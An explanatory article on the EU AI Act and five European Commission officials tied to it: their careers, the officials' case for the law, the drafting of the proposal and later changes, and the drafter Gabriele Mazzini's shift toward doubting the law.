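# Five European Commission officials and the EU AI Act: Sioli, Gross, Mazzini, Orssich and Heikkilä

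## The five officials, their posts and the law they worked on

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) in April 2021, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT, also written DG CONNECT) handled most of the Commission's work on it. Five of the department's officials helped to prepare the law or explained it to people outside the Commission: Lucilla Sioli, Kilian Gross, Gabriele Mazzini, Irina Orssich and Juha Heikkilä. Mazzini led the drafting, left in July 2024 and came to doubt the law, while the other four have argued for it.

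### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is a horizontal regulation, meaning that one law covers the technology across all industries instead of separate rules for medicine, banking, policing and so on. For most AI systems, the duties depend on how the system is used. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official outline of the law, the law has four levels of risk, and most systems pose little or none. The European AI Office (2026) gives spam filters and AI-enabled video games as examples of the lowest level.

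The top category covers uses that the EU considers a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods or rights. The Act bans nine such practices, including social scoring, reading the emotions of employees and pupils, and building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet indiscriminately. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026.

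High-risk systems are legal if they meet requirements that include risk management, sound data, record-keeping and human oversight. These systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in surgical robots or transport networks. Companies will be able to show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from European standards bodies. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

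Transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, chatbot users must now be told that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must carry a clear label. Other AI-generated content must carry a marking that software can detect; systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

The remaining part of the law concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many products. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most capable models, which carry what the Act calls systemic risk, must also address dangers of large-scale harm such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI itself, according to the European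 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, to help them comply. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for other breaches. The Commission itself oversees general-purpose models, AI systems whose supplier also made the underlying model, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee most other systems.

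The law took six years to make. In April 2018 the Commission published a strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, and then took advice from a High-Level Expert Group of outsiders. A White Paper followed in February 2020, with options for encouraging the use of AI while dealing with its risks. After a public consultation, the Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, and the member states' representatives approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, as the law firm Gide recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The chapter on general-purpose models was added in negotiations after the 2021 proposal, so someone who drafted the proposal did not necessarily write the whole law.

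### From Directorate A to the AI Office

A directorate-general is roughly the European Commission's equivalent of a national ministry. The Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* describes DG CNECT's business as supporting, funding and regulating digital technologies. Its directorates have letters and their units have numbers, so A/2 is the second unit of Directorate A.

Before 2024, Directorate A was called "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry". ISES Global's *Lucilla Sioli*, a biography from her time as its director, lists semiconductors, photonics and robotics alongside AI in the directorate's remit. The Commission unveiled the AI Office on 29 May 2024, and Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported the next day that it was a restructured Directorate A. The new posts took effect in mid-June. Semiconductors now belong to Directorate C.

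The AI Office is therefore not an independent agency. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice from July, still lists it as "Directorate CNECT A – AI Office". Its head works under DG CNECT's director-general, Roberto Viola, who works under a politician, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. The office enforces the AI Act and also funds AI research and encourages companies to adopt the technology, though many countries would separate enforcement from promotion.

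Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) gave the office's first line-up. Sioli became head of the office and Gross head of its regulatory unit. Cécile Huet took AI and robotics, Martin Bailey the unit for AI's benefits to society, and Małgorzata Nikowska innovation and policy coordination. The Commission still needed a head for the AI Safety unit and a chief scientific adviser. Bertuzzi (2025) reported Delescluse's appointment to the safety post in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* in December 2025, a year and a half after the office opened. By August 2026 Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, was chief scientific adviser. The European Commission's *European AI Office* now lists a sixth unit, for health and life science, and a second adviser, for international affairs.

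The office has grown but is still small for its task. In 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in AI Safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Politis reported that by August the safety and regulation units together employed 71 people. The Commission expects to add about 40 contract posts across the two units during 2027, if the budget allows.

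### Five careers

Lucilla Sioli is an economist with two doctorates, one from Southampton and one from the Catholic University of Milan. She has been a Commission civil servant since 1997, according to IHI's *Lucilla Sioli*, a biography from an EU health research partnership on whose board she sits. She ran Directorate A before it became the AI Office and has headed the office from the start. Her brief covers the Act, the EU's wider AI strategy and its research funding. She spoke as director in Luxembourg on 20 January 2026, at an event recorded in the Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce's *The AI Act in Action* (2026), and Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* lists her in the same post for 2026. No announcement of a successor has been found, so she very probably still held it in December.

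Kilian Gross, a German lawyer, began in the Commission's Legal Service. According to DIGITAL SME, he was deputy and acting head of a unit in the energy department from February 2010, and in November 2015 he joined the private office of Commissioner Günther Oettinger. There he handled digital files and later anti-fraud policy. On 16 January 2020 he became head of Unit A/2, which develops AI policy. He stayed head of the unit when it moved into the AI Office in June 2024 and was renamed "Regulation and Compliance", and he also became the office's deputy director. Besides his work on the AI Act, he led the legal team behind the European Chips Act, the EU's law on semiconductors.

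Gross no longer works on the AI Act. On 26 November 2025 the Commission announced his promotion to director for enabling and emerging technologies, with the start date still open, according to MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025). He would head Directorate C, which covers supercomputers, quantum technology and chips. EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross*, his speaker's biography for a 2025 conference, lists the new job as current and the AI Office as a past post. On 19 December Bertuzzi mentioned a recent departure from the AI Office that would bring further changes at the top. Gross therefore most likely moved in the last weeks of 2025, but the exact day and the name of his successor at A/2 are uncertain. Some older biographies are still in circulation, such as CPDP's *Kilian Gross*, from a data protection conference, which lists him as deputy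 director of the AI Office.

Irina Orssich is also a German lawyer. She studied law in Freiburg and European law in Saarbrücken and took her second state examination in Berlin, according to Knowledge4Innovation's *Irina Orssich*. Before AI, she worked on audiovisual policy and as a legal adviser on competition and state aid. Her usual title is head of sector for AI policy. A sector is a team within a unit, so she ranks below a head of unit like Gross but above an ordinary policy officer. Her responsibilities include the regulation of AI and its social and economic effects. The profile *Irina Orssich*, on the AI site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists her in expert groups on AI incidents and on risk and accountability. Neither biography is dated, and it is unconfirmed whether she still held the same post at the end of 2026.

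Juha Heikkilä came to AI policy from linguistics, in which he has a Cambridge doctorate. He appears to have joined the Commission in 1998 and taken over its robotics and AI unit in 2014, though his OECD profile, *Juha Heikkilä*, omits both dates. There he oversaw a large research funding programme, including a €700 million partnership with the robotics industry. His unit also had a leading part in the 2018 strategy. He later became adviser for artificial intelligence, to develop the international side of EU policy. The OECD profile's heading still lists him as head of the robotics unit, while its text gives the later post of adviser. Whether he still holds that post in late 2026 is also unconfirmed.

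Gabriele Mazzini had the least conventional career of the five. An Italian-trained lawyer, he worked at the EU's Court of Justice from 2001 to 2003 and in the European Parliament's Legal Service from 2004 to 2009, according to European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*. He then spent eight years in the United States, five of them with the Millennium Villages Project, a development programme in sub-Saharan Africa under the economist Jeffrey Sachs. He also worked with start-ups in New York. He has a master's degree from Harvard Law School and a doctorate in criminal law from Pavia, and can practise in Italy and New York. He joined the Commission in August 2017 to work on the law and policy of new technologies, and later became team leader for the AI Act.

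### Who wrote the proposal

Sources credit several people with drafting the AI Act proposal. In Euroconf's *Gabriele Mazzini*, a student-run conference at Harvard in February 2024 billed Mazzini as "the architect and lead author". The European Angel Summit made the more modest claim that he "designed and co-drafted" the text and co-authored the White Paper that preceded it. The EBRAINS biography of Gross says he "drafted with his team the proposal", but other versions, such as IAPP's *Kilian Gross*, credit the unit. Lexxion's *Tatjana Evas* describes Evas, another official, as a key member of the drafting and negotiating team, responsible for the technical requirements, standards and market surveillance.

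Conference biographies usually come from the speakers themselves, so these claims are not independent evidence. But they are compatible. Mazzini's team was very probably part of Gross's unit, in the directorate that Sioli ran, and a head of unit is responsible for texts that others write. Mazzini has the best personal claim to the design of the April 2021 proposal. Gross can fairly say that he led the unit that produced it and followed the negotiations to the end.

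ZEW's *CV of Kilian Gross* credits the White Paper to his unit, which may well be right, but he had arrived only about a month before it came out. By then, Mazzini had worked on AI policy for more than two years. Heikkilä's unit also contributed, working on the part about research and investment.

The commissioners adopt a proposal together, and Parliament and the Council then amend it, as they did heavily with the AI Act. None of the officials is therefore formally its author, and calling Mazzini or anyone else "the man who wrote the AI Act" would be an overstatement.

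### What officials may say in public

The Staff Regulations, the EU law on the employment of its civil servants, limit what all five can say. Article 17a gives officials freedom of expression, "with due respect to the principles of loyalty and impartiality". An official who wants to publish something about the EU's work must inform the institution beforehand. The institution then has 30 working days to object, but only if it can demonstrate that the text could seriously prejudice the EU's legitimate interests. If it does not object in that time, the official may publish. Article 12 more generally requires officials to avoid conduct that might reflect badly on their position.

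Article 17 prohibits former officials from disclosing information they received in their work unless it is already public. Article 16 requires them to behave with integrity and discretion when they accept new posts, and to notify the institution of any new occupation they take up within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid work that relates to their last three years of service and conflicts with its interests. For someone who left in July 2024, the two-year period ended in July 2026. Former officials have no general duty to keep defending the institution's policy.

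A serving official who speaks at a conference is in practice presenting the Commission's position, and would need unusual courage to call its main AI law a mistake. The fact that Sioli, Gross, Orssich and Heikkilä have not done so is therefore weak evidence of what they privately think. Their concessions deserve more weight than their praise, because loyalty explains praise more easily. Anything Mazzini said in the law's favour before he left the Commission is weak evidence for the same reason, and some of the later change in his tone may reflect new freedom more than new opinions. He can now publish his judgement of the law, but he cannot release confidential drafts or internal notes to support his account of how the Commission arrived at it.

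## The case for the AI Act made by Sioli, Gross, Orssich and Heikkilä

Of the four officials who defend the AI Act, Sioli has made the fullest public case. She made it on 28 August 2025 in an interview with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025). Her interviewer, Laura Caroli, had taken part in some of the negotiations over the Act and did not challenge her figures. Orssich made much of the same case on 17 June 2021 in *Shaping the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an interview with the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. Gross and Heikkilä have made far fewer public arguments of their own.

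### Trust as a part of innovation policy

Sioli argued that Europe's economy gains from AI only if businesses and citizens use it, that they will use it only if they trust it, and that rules give them a reason to trust it. She therefore called innovation policy and trust policy "two sides of the same coin", and pointed out that at least three or four of her office's six units work on policy, research funding and innovation.

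Orssich said some of the fear of AI comes from science fiction, but people also worry about what happens to their data and whether a system will discriminate against them. She compared the proposed law to the rules for cars, which must pass an assessment before anyone can sell them. High-risk AI would go through a similar check, and the user would get clear information about the system, like the leaflet that comes with a box of pills.

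The argument is plausible. An employer that buys software to sort job applications usually cannot tell whether the developer trained it on biased data. If a law forces the developer to check, cautious employers may buy software they would otherwise avoid. But Sioli gave CSIS no figures showing that regulation has had this effect on AI, and the effect could be small if companies hold back mainly because of cost or a lack of skills.

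The argument is also the Commission's official line, so five years of repetition by people at the Commission does not amount to independent support. Orssich used the same image of the coin in 2021, introducing it with "we always say". Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general of DG CNECT, said in a speech in German that trust had been decisive in the Commission's choice to propose the law (Nikolay, 2024). Commissioner Virkkunen made the same argument at a conference in autumn 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

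Sioli was still making the case for the Act in Luxembourg on 20 January 2026. According to ITnation's *The EU AI Act, unpacked* (2026), she acknowledged that companies and people outside Europe had criticised it. "We want users to use AI," she said, and argued that many organisations would struggle to trust the technology without a legal framework. This is the clearest of her few known statements about the law from 2026.

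### Why Europe fell behind

Caroli asked Sioli whether regulation keeps Europe from leading in AI. Sioli blamed the history of Europe's markets instead. The single market took a long time to form, and employment and capital markets are still fragmented among 27 countries, so a company with a good product finds it harder to grow. The largest online platforms are therefore mostly American, although Europe has some, such as Spotify and Booking.com. Platforms come with cloud computing and large amounts of data, which developers need to train AI models. Europe also has fewer places like Silicon Valley or Seattle, where digital companies cluster.

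The dates support Sioli's account. American platforms were dominant long before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the Act's first bans took effect only in February 2025, so the law cannot have caused the gap. It could still widen the gap, which her history does not rule out.

Sioli cited AI "gigafactories" as evidence that the law has not frightened investors away. These are very large computing centres for training the most advanced models, and the EU wanted at least four or five of them. The public sector would pay for part, and private companies would run most of them. When the Commission asked who might want to invest, it received more than 76 expressions of interest. She said the replies had surprised and even overwhelmed her colleagues, and showed that investors understood the Act. She added that Europe's existing "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that start-ups and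 universities can use for free, were already full.

This is good evidence of demand for computing power but weak evidence about the AI Act. An expression of interest doesn't commit anyone to spend money, and the offer came with public money. A computing centre is also not a high-risk AI system, so a company could want to build one and still think the rules for hiring software or medical devices are a mistake.

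### How much of AI the law leaves alone

Sioli also argued that the law is narrow. She told CSIS that she "would say that 90 percent" of the AI market is unregulated, because the rules cover only uses that carry particular risks. The law also exempts research and development. Sioli did not explain how she arrived at the 90 percent figure, so it is best treated as a rough estimate from someone with an interest in a high number.

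Orssich had explained the reasoning behind this in 2021. The Commission chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the whole technology. Data protection, consumer and anti-discrimination law already applied to AI. The new law would deal with risks specific to AI and make the older laws easier to apply. For instance, a system that uses poor data to rank job applicants may break anti-discrimination law without anyone being able to prove it. Requirements on data quality and documentation are meant to prevent such violations, or at least to leave evidence of them.

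Most systems would face no new duties. Orssich's interviewer gave the example of an algorithm that recommends jeans, and she agreed and added systems that suggest books, music or films. Companies could adopt voluntary codes of conduct for these. A heading in Orssich's slides from the same month reads "Most AI systems will not be high-risk" (Orssich, 2021). Even within a sensitive field such as education or employment, she told the think tank, the law would cover only particular uses. Those uses are listed in an annex so that the EU can update the list when new risks appear.

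The law's narrow scope weakens the argument about trust. If 90% of the market has no special rules, the Act can do little directly to make people trust that 90%. Sioli and Orssich could reasonably answer that nobody needs a law to trust a film recommendation, and that trust is scarce mainly where mistakes are serious. But if so, the promised boost to adoption is smaller than the phrase "trust in AI" suggests.

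Another objection is that existing law was enough. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Bavaria, made it at a hearing of the digital committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, on 15 May 2024. He said that AI did not operate in a legal vacuum and that the AI Act was unnecessary, according to the verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024). He also complained that the text had grown from 120 pages to 450 while its definitions of AI and of high risk remained vague. Orssich would agree that there was no legal vacuum, but they differ on whether the old laws work when nobody can see how a system reached its decision.

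Orssich conceded in 2021 that the final law might be very different from the proposal. The Act did differ greatly, most obviously in its chapter on general-purpose models. Her account of a law that regulates only uses therefore describes the proposal accurately but doesn't cover that chapter.

### One law in place of 27

Sioli told CSIS that without the AI Act, Europe might have ended up with 27 AI acts. In *View of AI from the European Commission*, Sioli (2024) had already named legal certainty for businesses across the member states as a purpose of the law. This may be her best argument, because she believes fragmented markets hold Europe back, and a separate AI law in each country would fragment them further.

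Gross represented the Commission at the Bundestag hearing on how much freedom the Act leaves to national governments. IEU Monitoring (2024) reported that he described the planned AI Office there. The Commission also sent the committee written answers (*Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog zur Vorbereitung der Sitzung des Digitalausschusses*, 2024). Gross's unit was responsible for the subject, so the answers are a good guide to the position he was there to defend, though they are not evidence of his personal views.

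The European Commission described the Act as a product safety law that fully harmonises requirements for AI systems, so national parliaments cannot add their own unless the Act expressly allows it. The Commission therefore advised against extra national duties to register AI systems, since the EU was already setting up a database of high-risk systems. It listed a few exceptions. For example, countries may pass stricter laws on using facial recognition on recorded footage. They may also give workers more protection, but the Commission wanted such laws to govern how employers use AI, not how the product is designed.

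Some businesses that must follow the law want the same thing. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startup Association told the committee that most founders aim at the European market from the start, and that a patchwork of rules would hinder them. Her support counts for more than an official's, particularly because she was also worried about bureaucracy.

The AI Act is a single law, but it has many enforcers, and the AI Office cannot give orders to the national authorities that supervise AI systems. The Commission acknowledged that countries were taking very different approaches: Spain had created one agency for AI, while Denmark had chosen its digital agency to coordinate several authorities. Glauner had heard that Germany had 200 or 300 market surveillance authorities. ITnation reported from the January 2026 event that even Luxembourg has ten agencies involved. The Commission's remedy is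 a board of member states that exchanges good practice and tries to prevent conflicting interpretations. In a February 2025 webinar, IIEA's *Enforcing the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Sioli considered how her office could help regulators in different sectors and countries work together.

### Overlap with other laws

Companies also have to combine the AI Act with laws they already follow, several of which the Commission discussed in its answers to the Bundestag. A robot that already falls under machinery law needs a further assessment of the risks from its AI. Financial supervisors will normally check the high-risk systems that banks use. The AI Act's duty to label AI-generated content should help enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by making it easier for platforms to detect fakes.

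The AI Act overlaps with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but Orssich argued in 2021 that it would be "much slimmer than GDPR". She gave the example of a facial recognition system for the streets of every German city. The AI Act would require one assessment before the system went on sale anywhere in Europe, whereas the GDPR requires a new assessment for each place that uses it. She also said that the Commission did not want rules that only companies with "an army of lawyers" could follow. It could not exempt small companies, because their systems can be just as risky, but it would let them test products with regulators in "regulatory sandboxes".

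Her comparison is correct but incomplete, because the AI Act does not replace the GDPR. The Commission told the Bundestag that data protection rules continue to apply in full to facial recognition. A city that buys the system therefore still has to make its own GDPR assessment, in addition to the supplier's assessment under the AI Act.

IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, lists Gross on a 2024 conference panel about "distributed enforcement" and the Act's interplay with other laws, and on a 2025 panel about "bridging" the GDPR and the AI Act. Bitkom's *Workshop European Commission* (2025) lists a session with him in Berlin on 17 September 2025. None of these listings includes what he said. According to IAPP, his unit prepared guidance and secondary legislation, and supported the standards and codes of practice.

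### Standards and the question of delay

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. The Commission told the Bundestag that this keeps the law up to date, because standards bodies can revise a specification quickly and often. In May 2023 it asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC for the first standards, which it expected by the end of April 2025.

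The standards were late. Robert Kilian, who runs the certification company CertifAI, had warned at the hearing that businesses needed them by autumn 2025 to prepare. When Sioli spoke to CSIS in August 2025, four months after the deadline, the standards bodies had until the end of the month only to report their progress.

Sioli did not defend the original August 2026 date for the high-risk rules. She said some companies wanted a postponement because they doubted that the standards would be ready. The Commission was still assessing the matter, she said, and would make a proposal "relatively soon". Only Parliament and the Council could change the date. By the following April, both had taken positions in favour of a delay, Soares (2026) reported in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*.

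This was quite a large concession for a serving official. Sioli could accept a delay without giving up her view of the law, because the dispute was about timing. But the delay exposed a weakness in the law's design. The Commission had made its most important rules depend on documents that other organisations write, and it could not speed up their work.

### The Code of Practice

For general-purpose models, the Commission used a quicker method. It appointed 17 international experts to write the Code of Practice, which the Commission and the member states then endorsed as adequate. Sioli stressed to CSIS that the Commission had not written the code itself.

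More than 25 companies had signed by late August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Providers whose models were already on the European market when the duties began had until summer 2027 to comply.

Caroli asked what would happen to companies that refused to sign. Sioli answered that they still have to obey the law and must show in some other way that they do. She described the Code as a kind of checklist that her staff can go through when they check a company that has signed. A company that chooses its own method will have to answer more questions. She said this was not unfriendly, because the office needs more information in such cases. She also spoke of trust that "goes in both directions" between the Commission and the signatories, many of whom had contributed to the drafting.

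The arrangement is sensible for a small office, but it makes the Code hard to refuse, though voluntary in law, and it gave companies a say in the list against which the Commission now checks them. It therefore matters a great deal whether the office can look beyond the list. In a keynote on 19 July 2025, *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, Sioli mentioned a contract to build up the office's capacity for evaluation and enforcement, and a network of outside evaluators. A year later, as enforcement was about to begin, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and that the Commission reserved the right to interview the companies' staff during investigations.

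### The coordinated plan with member states

On the day it proposed the AI Act, the Commission also published an updated coordinated plan with the member states, which Gross's unit had prepared. In 2021 an interviewer asked Orssich why the media had paid far more attention to the regulation than to the plan. She suggested that everybody likes to complain about "these people in Brussels regulating again", and that a regulation lasts longer than the measures in the plan.

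She had been responsible for coordinating AI strategies with the member states. Officials from the Commission and the national governments had met regularly since June 2018 and agreed on a first plan that December. Each country was to write its own AI strategy, but the strategies had to be compatible so that one country could build on another's research strengths. Most had adopted one by mid-2021. The updated plan covered innovation, finance and help for small companies, and added chapters on fields such as health, agriculture and the climate.

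The plan matters to the officials' case because they present regulation as one part of a wider policy. Sioli did the same in 2025 with its successor, the AI Continent Action Plan. She compared it with the American government's AI Action Plan of that July and found that both encourage open-source AI, training for workers and the use of AI by public authorities. These similarities are real, but they concern spending and promotion, so they do not help to settle whether the AI Act is a good law.

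### The United States, China and the Global South

In reply to American complaints about fear and overregulation in Europe, Sioli told CSIS that there is no trade-off between innovation and regulation. She preferred to talk about cooperation, and was not sure that AI development should be described as a race. The EU and the United States both belonged to an international network of AI safety institutes, which had recently met in Canada. Its members exchange methods and test models together, for instance to see how a model behaves in different languages.

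She was more guarded about China, which had just published a plan for the global governance of AI. She welcomed any offer of dialogue but said she did not yet know what this one would lead to. In her view, responsible AI has to include data protection and respect for copyright as well as protection against biological or nuclear dangers. She acknowledged that this might be uncomfortable for "certain parts of the world". She also described a European project to develop algorithms that countries in the Global South could retrain on their own data, for purposes such as recognising cancer and preparing for disasters.

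Heikkilä's field is international policy, so he would be the natural person to explain how the AI Act fits into it, but no speech or interview has come to light in which he argues for the law. The record of his earlier work on robotics funding and the 2018 strategy likewise shows what his unit did but not how he argued for it. He belongs among the law's defenders because of his post, and it would be wrong to credit him with Sioli's or Orssich's arguments.

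## Gabriele Mazzini: from drafting the AI Act to doubting it

By September 2025, fourteen months after leaving the Commission, Mazzini doubted the case for regulating AI technology at all. He had made several of his criticisms before he left, and most are about what others added to his proposal. But he also came to reject the horizontal approach, which he had earlier defended.

### The design he defended in office

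While he was an official, Mazzini wrote a paper on AI and EU law in 2019 and later, with Salvatore Scalzo, one on the key concepts of the 2021 proposal. Around March 2024, just after the European Parliament approved the text, he explained the law to a general audience in *How can we reach international consensus on AI regulation?*, a podcast from the Ralph Bunche Institute in New York.

The drafters first had to define AI, a term whose meaning scientists dispute. They started from the OECD's 2019 definition because they wanted one that countries outside Europe could accept. The OECD listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as the outputs of an AI system, and the Commission added "content". The Commission also wrote an annex of techniques that would count as AI: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical methods. Mazzini said the aim was to leave out traditionally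 programmed software. Adding "content" meant that the definition covered systems like ChatGPT more than a year before ChatGPT existed. Falling under the definition created few duties by itself, because the duties depended on what people used a system for.

The high-risk rules follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's usual pattern for product safety. It relies on harmonised standards and requires the supplier to state the product's intended purpose, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must state that purpose in the instructions, and the employer may use the software only for that. This works well for a product with a definite use but poorly for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its purposes in advance.

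Mazzini also defended the choice of one law for all industries. He said AI affects so many of them that the EU should regulate it as equally as possible across sectors. He asked why AI in education should face different rules from AI in the workplace if the goal in both was to prevent discrimination.

Mazzini was "very skeptical" that AI could cause human extinction, and said the drafters had never considered the risk of a system getting out of control. They had worried about concrete harms, such as an unsafe medical device or a bank's software that discriminates between borrowers. He thought the scientists who had called for a pause deserved attention, but he feared that some companies were using the alarm to obtain licensing rules that would keep competitors out. The final Act went well beyond his design by listing loss of control among the dangers that providers of the most capable models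 must address.

Even then he worried about overlaps between the many digital laws the EU had passed in five years. He said these overlaps could create uncertainty and weaken the protection the laws were supposed to give.

### How the general-purpose rules entered the law

The 2021 proposal contained no rules for the models behind chatbots. Mazzini (2025) traced what happened next in slides for a talk in Zurich. The Council already wanted a narrower law that was easier to comply with, and Parliament a broader one with stricter protection of rights, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Council settled its position six days later. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 included rules for "foundation models", which the final Act calls general-purpose models.

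The member states had begun to debate general-purpose AI systems before ChatGPT's launch, and the Council's text of December 2022 already had a short part on them. ChatGPT made the subject urgent and moved attention from the systems to the models inside them.

Mazzini told the Ralph Bunche Institute that the Commission was in contact with American officials during the last stage of work on the Act, and that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 influenced its thinking. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. The EU then went further and wrote its two sets of duties, the second for models with systemic risk. Open-source models are exempt from two of the basic duties, on technical documentation and on information for companies that build on the model, but not from the copyright duties or the second set.

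### Training compute as the dividing line

The negotiators used the amount of computation in training to decide which models fell under the stricter of the two sets of duties. In *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an interview for the business school IESE from 21 June and 1 July 2024, Samila asked Mazzini why. He said that they had to decide very quickly and that compute was the only somewhat clear criterion. The American order had used it too. He added that compute takes account of two other measures of scale, the amount of training data and the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts as it learns.

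The usual estimate makes the connection plain:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

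6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The Act set the threshold at 10^25, and this model is at 3.6 times that level. With the same training data, a model would reach the threshold at about 110 billion parameters. One with 70 billion would stay below it, at 6.3 × 10^24.

A model above the threshold counts as having systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below it, based on other factors listed in an annex. This second route is needed because compute measures the effort that went into a model and gives little direct information about what the model can do. The Commission may also change the threshold. Mazzini called this power crucial because a model that had seemed large two years earlier no longer did. No change has come to light, in the 2026 amendments or elsewhere, so the threshold is very probably still 10^25.

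### Doubts in his last weeks as an official

Mazzini still defended the law in the IESE interview. He argued that Europe had gained a first-mover advantage because companies that want to sell in its large market must follow its rules and other governments will look at the Act before writing their own laws.

This is an advantage for European lawmakers but not necessarily for European companies, as Mazzini partly acknowledged. A European start-up has to deal with the Act in its home market from the beginning, while a foreign competitor can grow elsewhere first and deal with it later, when it can afford more lawyers.

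He was blunter about small firms, saying "I'm not sure we managed to find the proper balance there." The Act gave these firms some help, including priority access to regulatory sandboxes. But he thought the EU should have been bolder and could have exempted companies from some rules until they reached a certain size.

He also told Samila that any rule is a constraint, and that Europe's preference for preventing harm in advance could hold innovation back. A year later Sioli told CSIS that there was no trade-off between the two. Mazzini's remark deserves some weight because he was still an official when he made it. However, IESE published the interview only after he had left, and he may already have known that he was going.

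### His departure and the "regulatory bar"

Mazzini left the Commission in July 2024, after seven years. The only known explanation is in the summary of SHIFT's podcast episode *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2024), recorded at a conference in Vienna. According to the summary, he quit because of concerns about the law's implementation and its effect on European competitiveness. This is the programme's wording, not his, but it fits what he had told IESE. The summary does not rule out more ordinary reasons, such as wanting a change once the law was finished.

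He became a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab and a fellow at MIT Connection Science. EY's *Gabriele Mazzini*, a profile on the consulting firm's website, also describes him as a speaker, lecturer and adviser on AI governance. He therefore has a professional interest in the subject, but that interest does not clearly favour one side, since complicated rules create work for advisers.

Mazzini's best-known remark from this period reached the European Parliament second-hand. On 17 September 2024, Mathilde Androuët, a member of the Patriots for Europe group, put a written question to the Commission (E-001729/2024) titled *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Androuët, 2024). She reported that Mazzini had "apparently" said that "the regulatory bar may have been placed too high", a more tentative remark than her title suggests. By her account,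 he feared that legal uncertainty would paralyse European firms and benefit the American technology giants. She cited a Bloomberg column of 1 August, the day the Act entered into force, and asked whether the Commission shared his "fears and regrets".

No answer to her question has been found, but the Commission's answer to another question about the Act's burdens suggests its position. Virkkunen (2025) repeated in January 2025 that the law leaves most systems unregulated, and added that companies can assess many of the high-risk ones themselves. This does not address the fear that Androuët attributed to Mazzini, because a company that cannot tell whether its product is high-risk has a problem even if very few products are.

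He gave another interview, to Trending Topics, at the TED AI conference in Vienna. Its title calls him "AI Act Architect" and quotes him as saying "What we Have in Place Now is Way More Than Enough". The title gives little context, but the remark suggests that he did not want further AI laws.

### The criticisms of spring 2025

Mazzini set out his objections in most detail in spring 2025, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*. Spence wrote the two-part piece in Mazzini's voice for Brighteye, a venture capital firm that invests in education companies, and the choice of topics partly reflects that audience.

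Mazzini objected to the ban on AI systems that read the emotions of pupils and employees. He accepted the concerns about privacy and accuracy, but thought such systems could help keep students engaged, adapt lessons to them and support their mental health. He thought the GDPR already covered the risks, and that well-defined safeguards would have been better than a ban. Glauner had similarly argued at the Bundestag that existing law was enough. Mazzini also pointed out that the ban was not in the Commission's proposal and came from Parliament.

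He also criticised the ban on biometric categorisation, meaning the use of data such as faces to infer someone's race, religion, political views or sexual orientation. He argued that a developer may need to detect race to find and correct racial bias, and that the ban applies regardless of context or outcome. He overstated his case, because the ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, and another article lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. A company unsure where the exceptions end might still avoid such work. This ban was also added later, as the 2021 proposal mainly required users of either kind of system to inform the people exposed to it.

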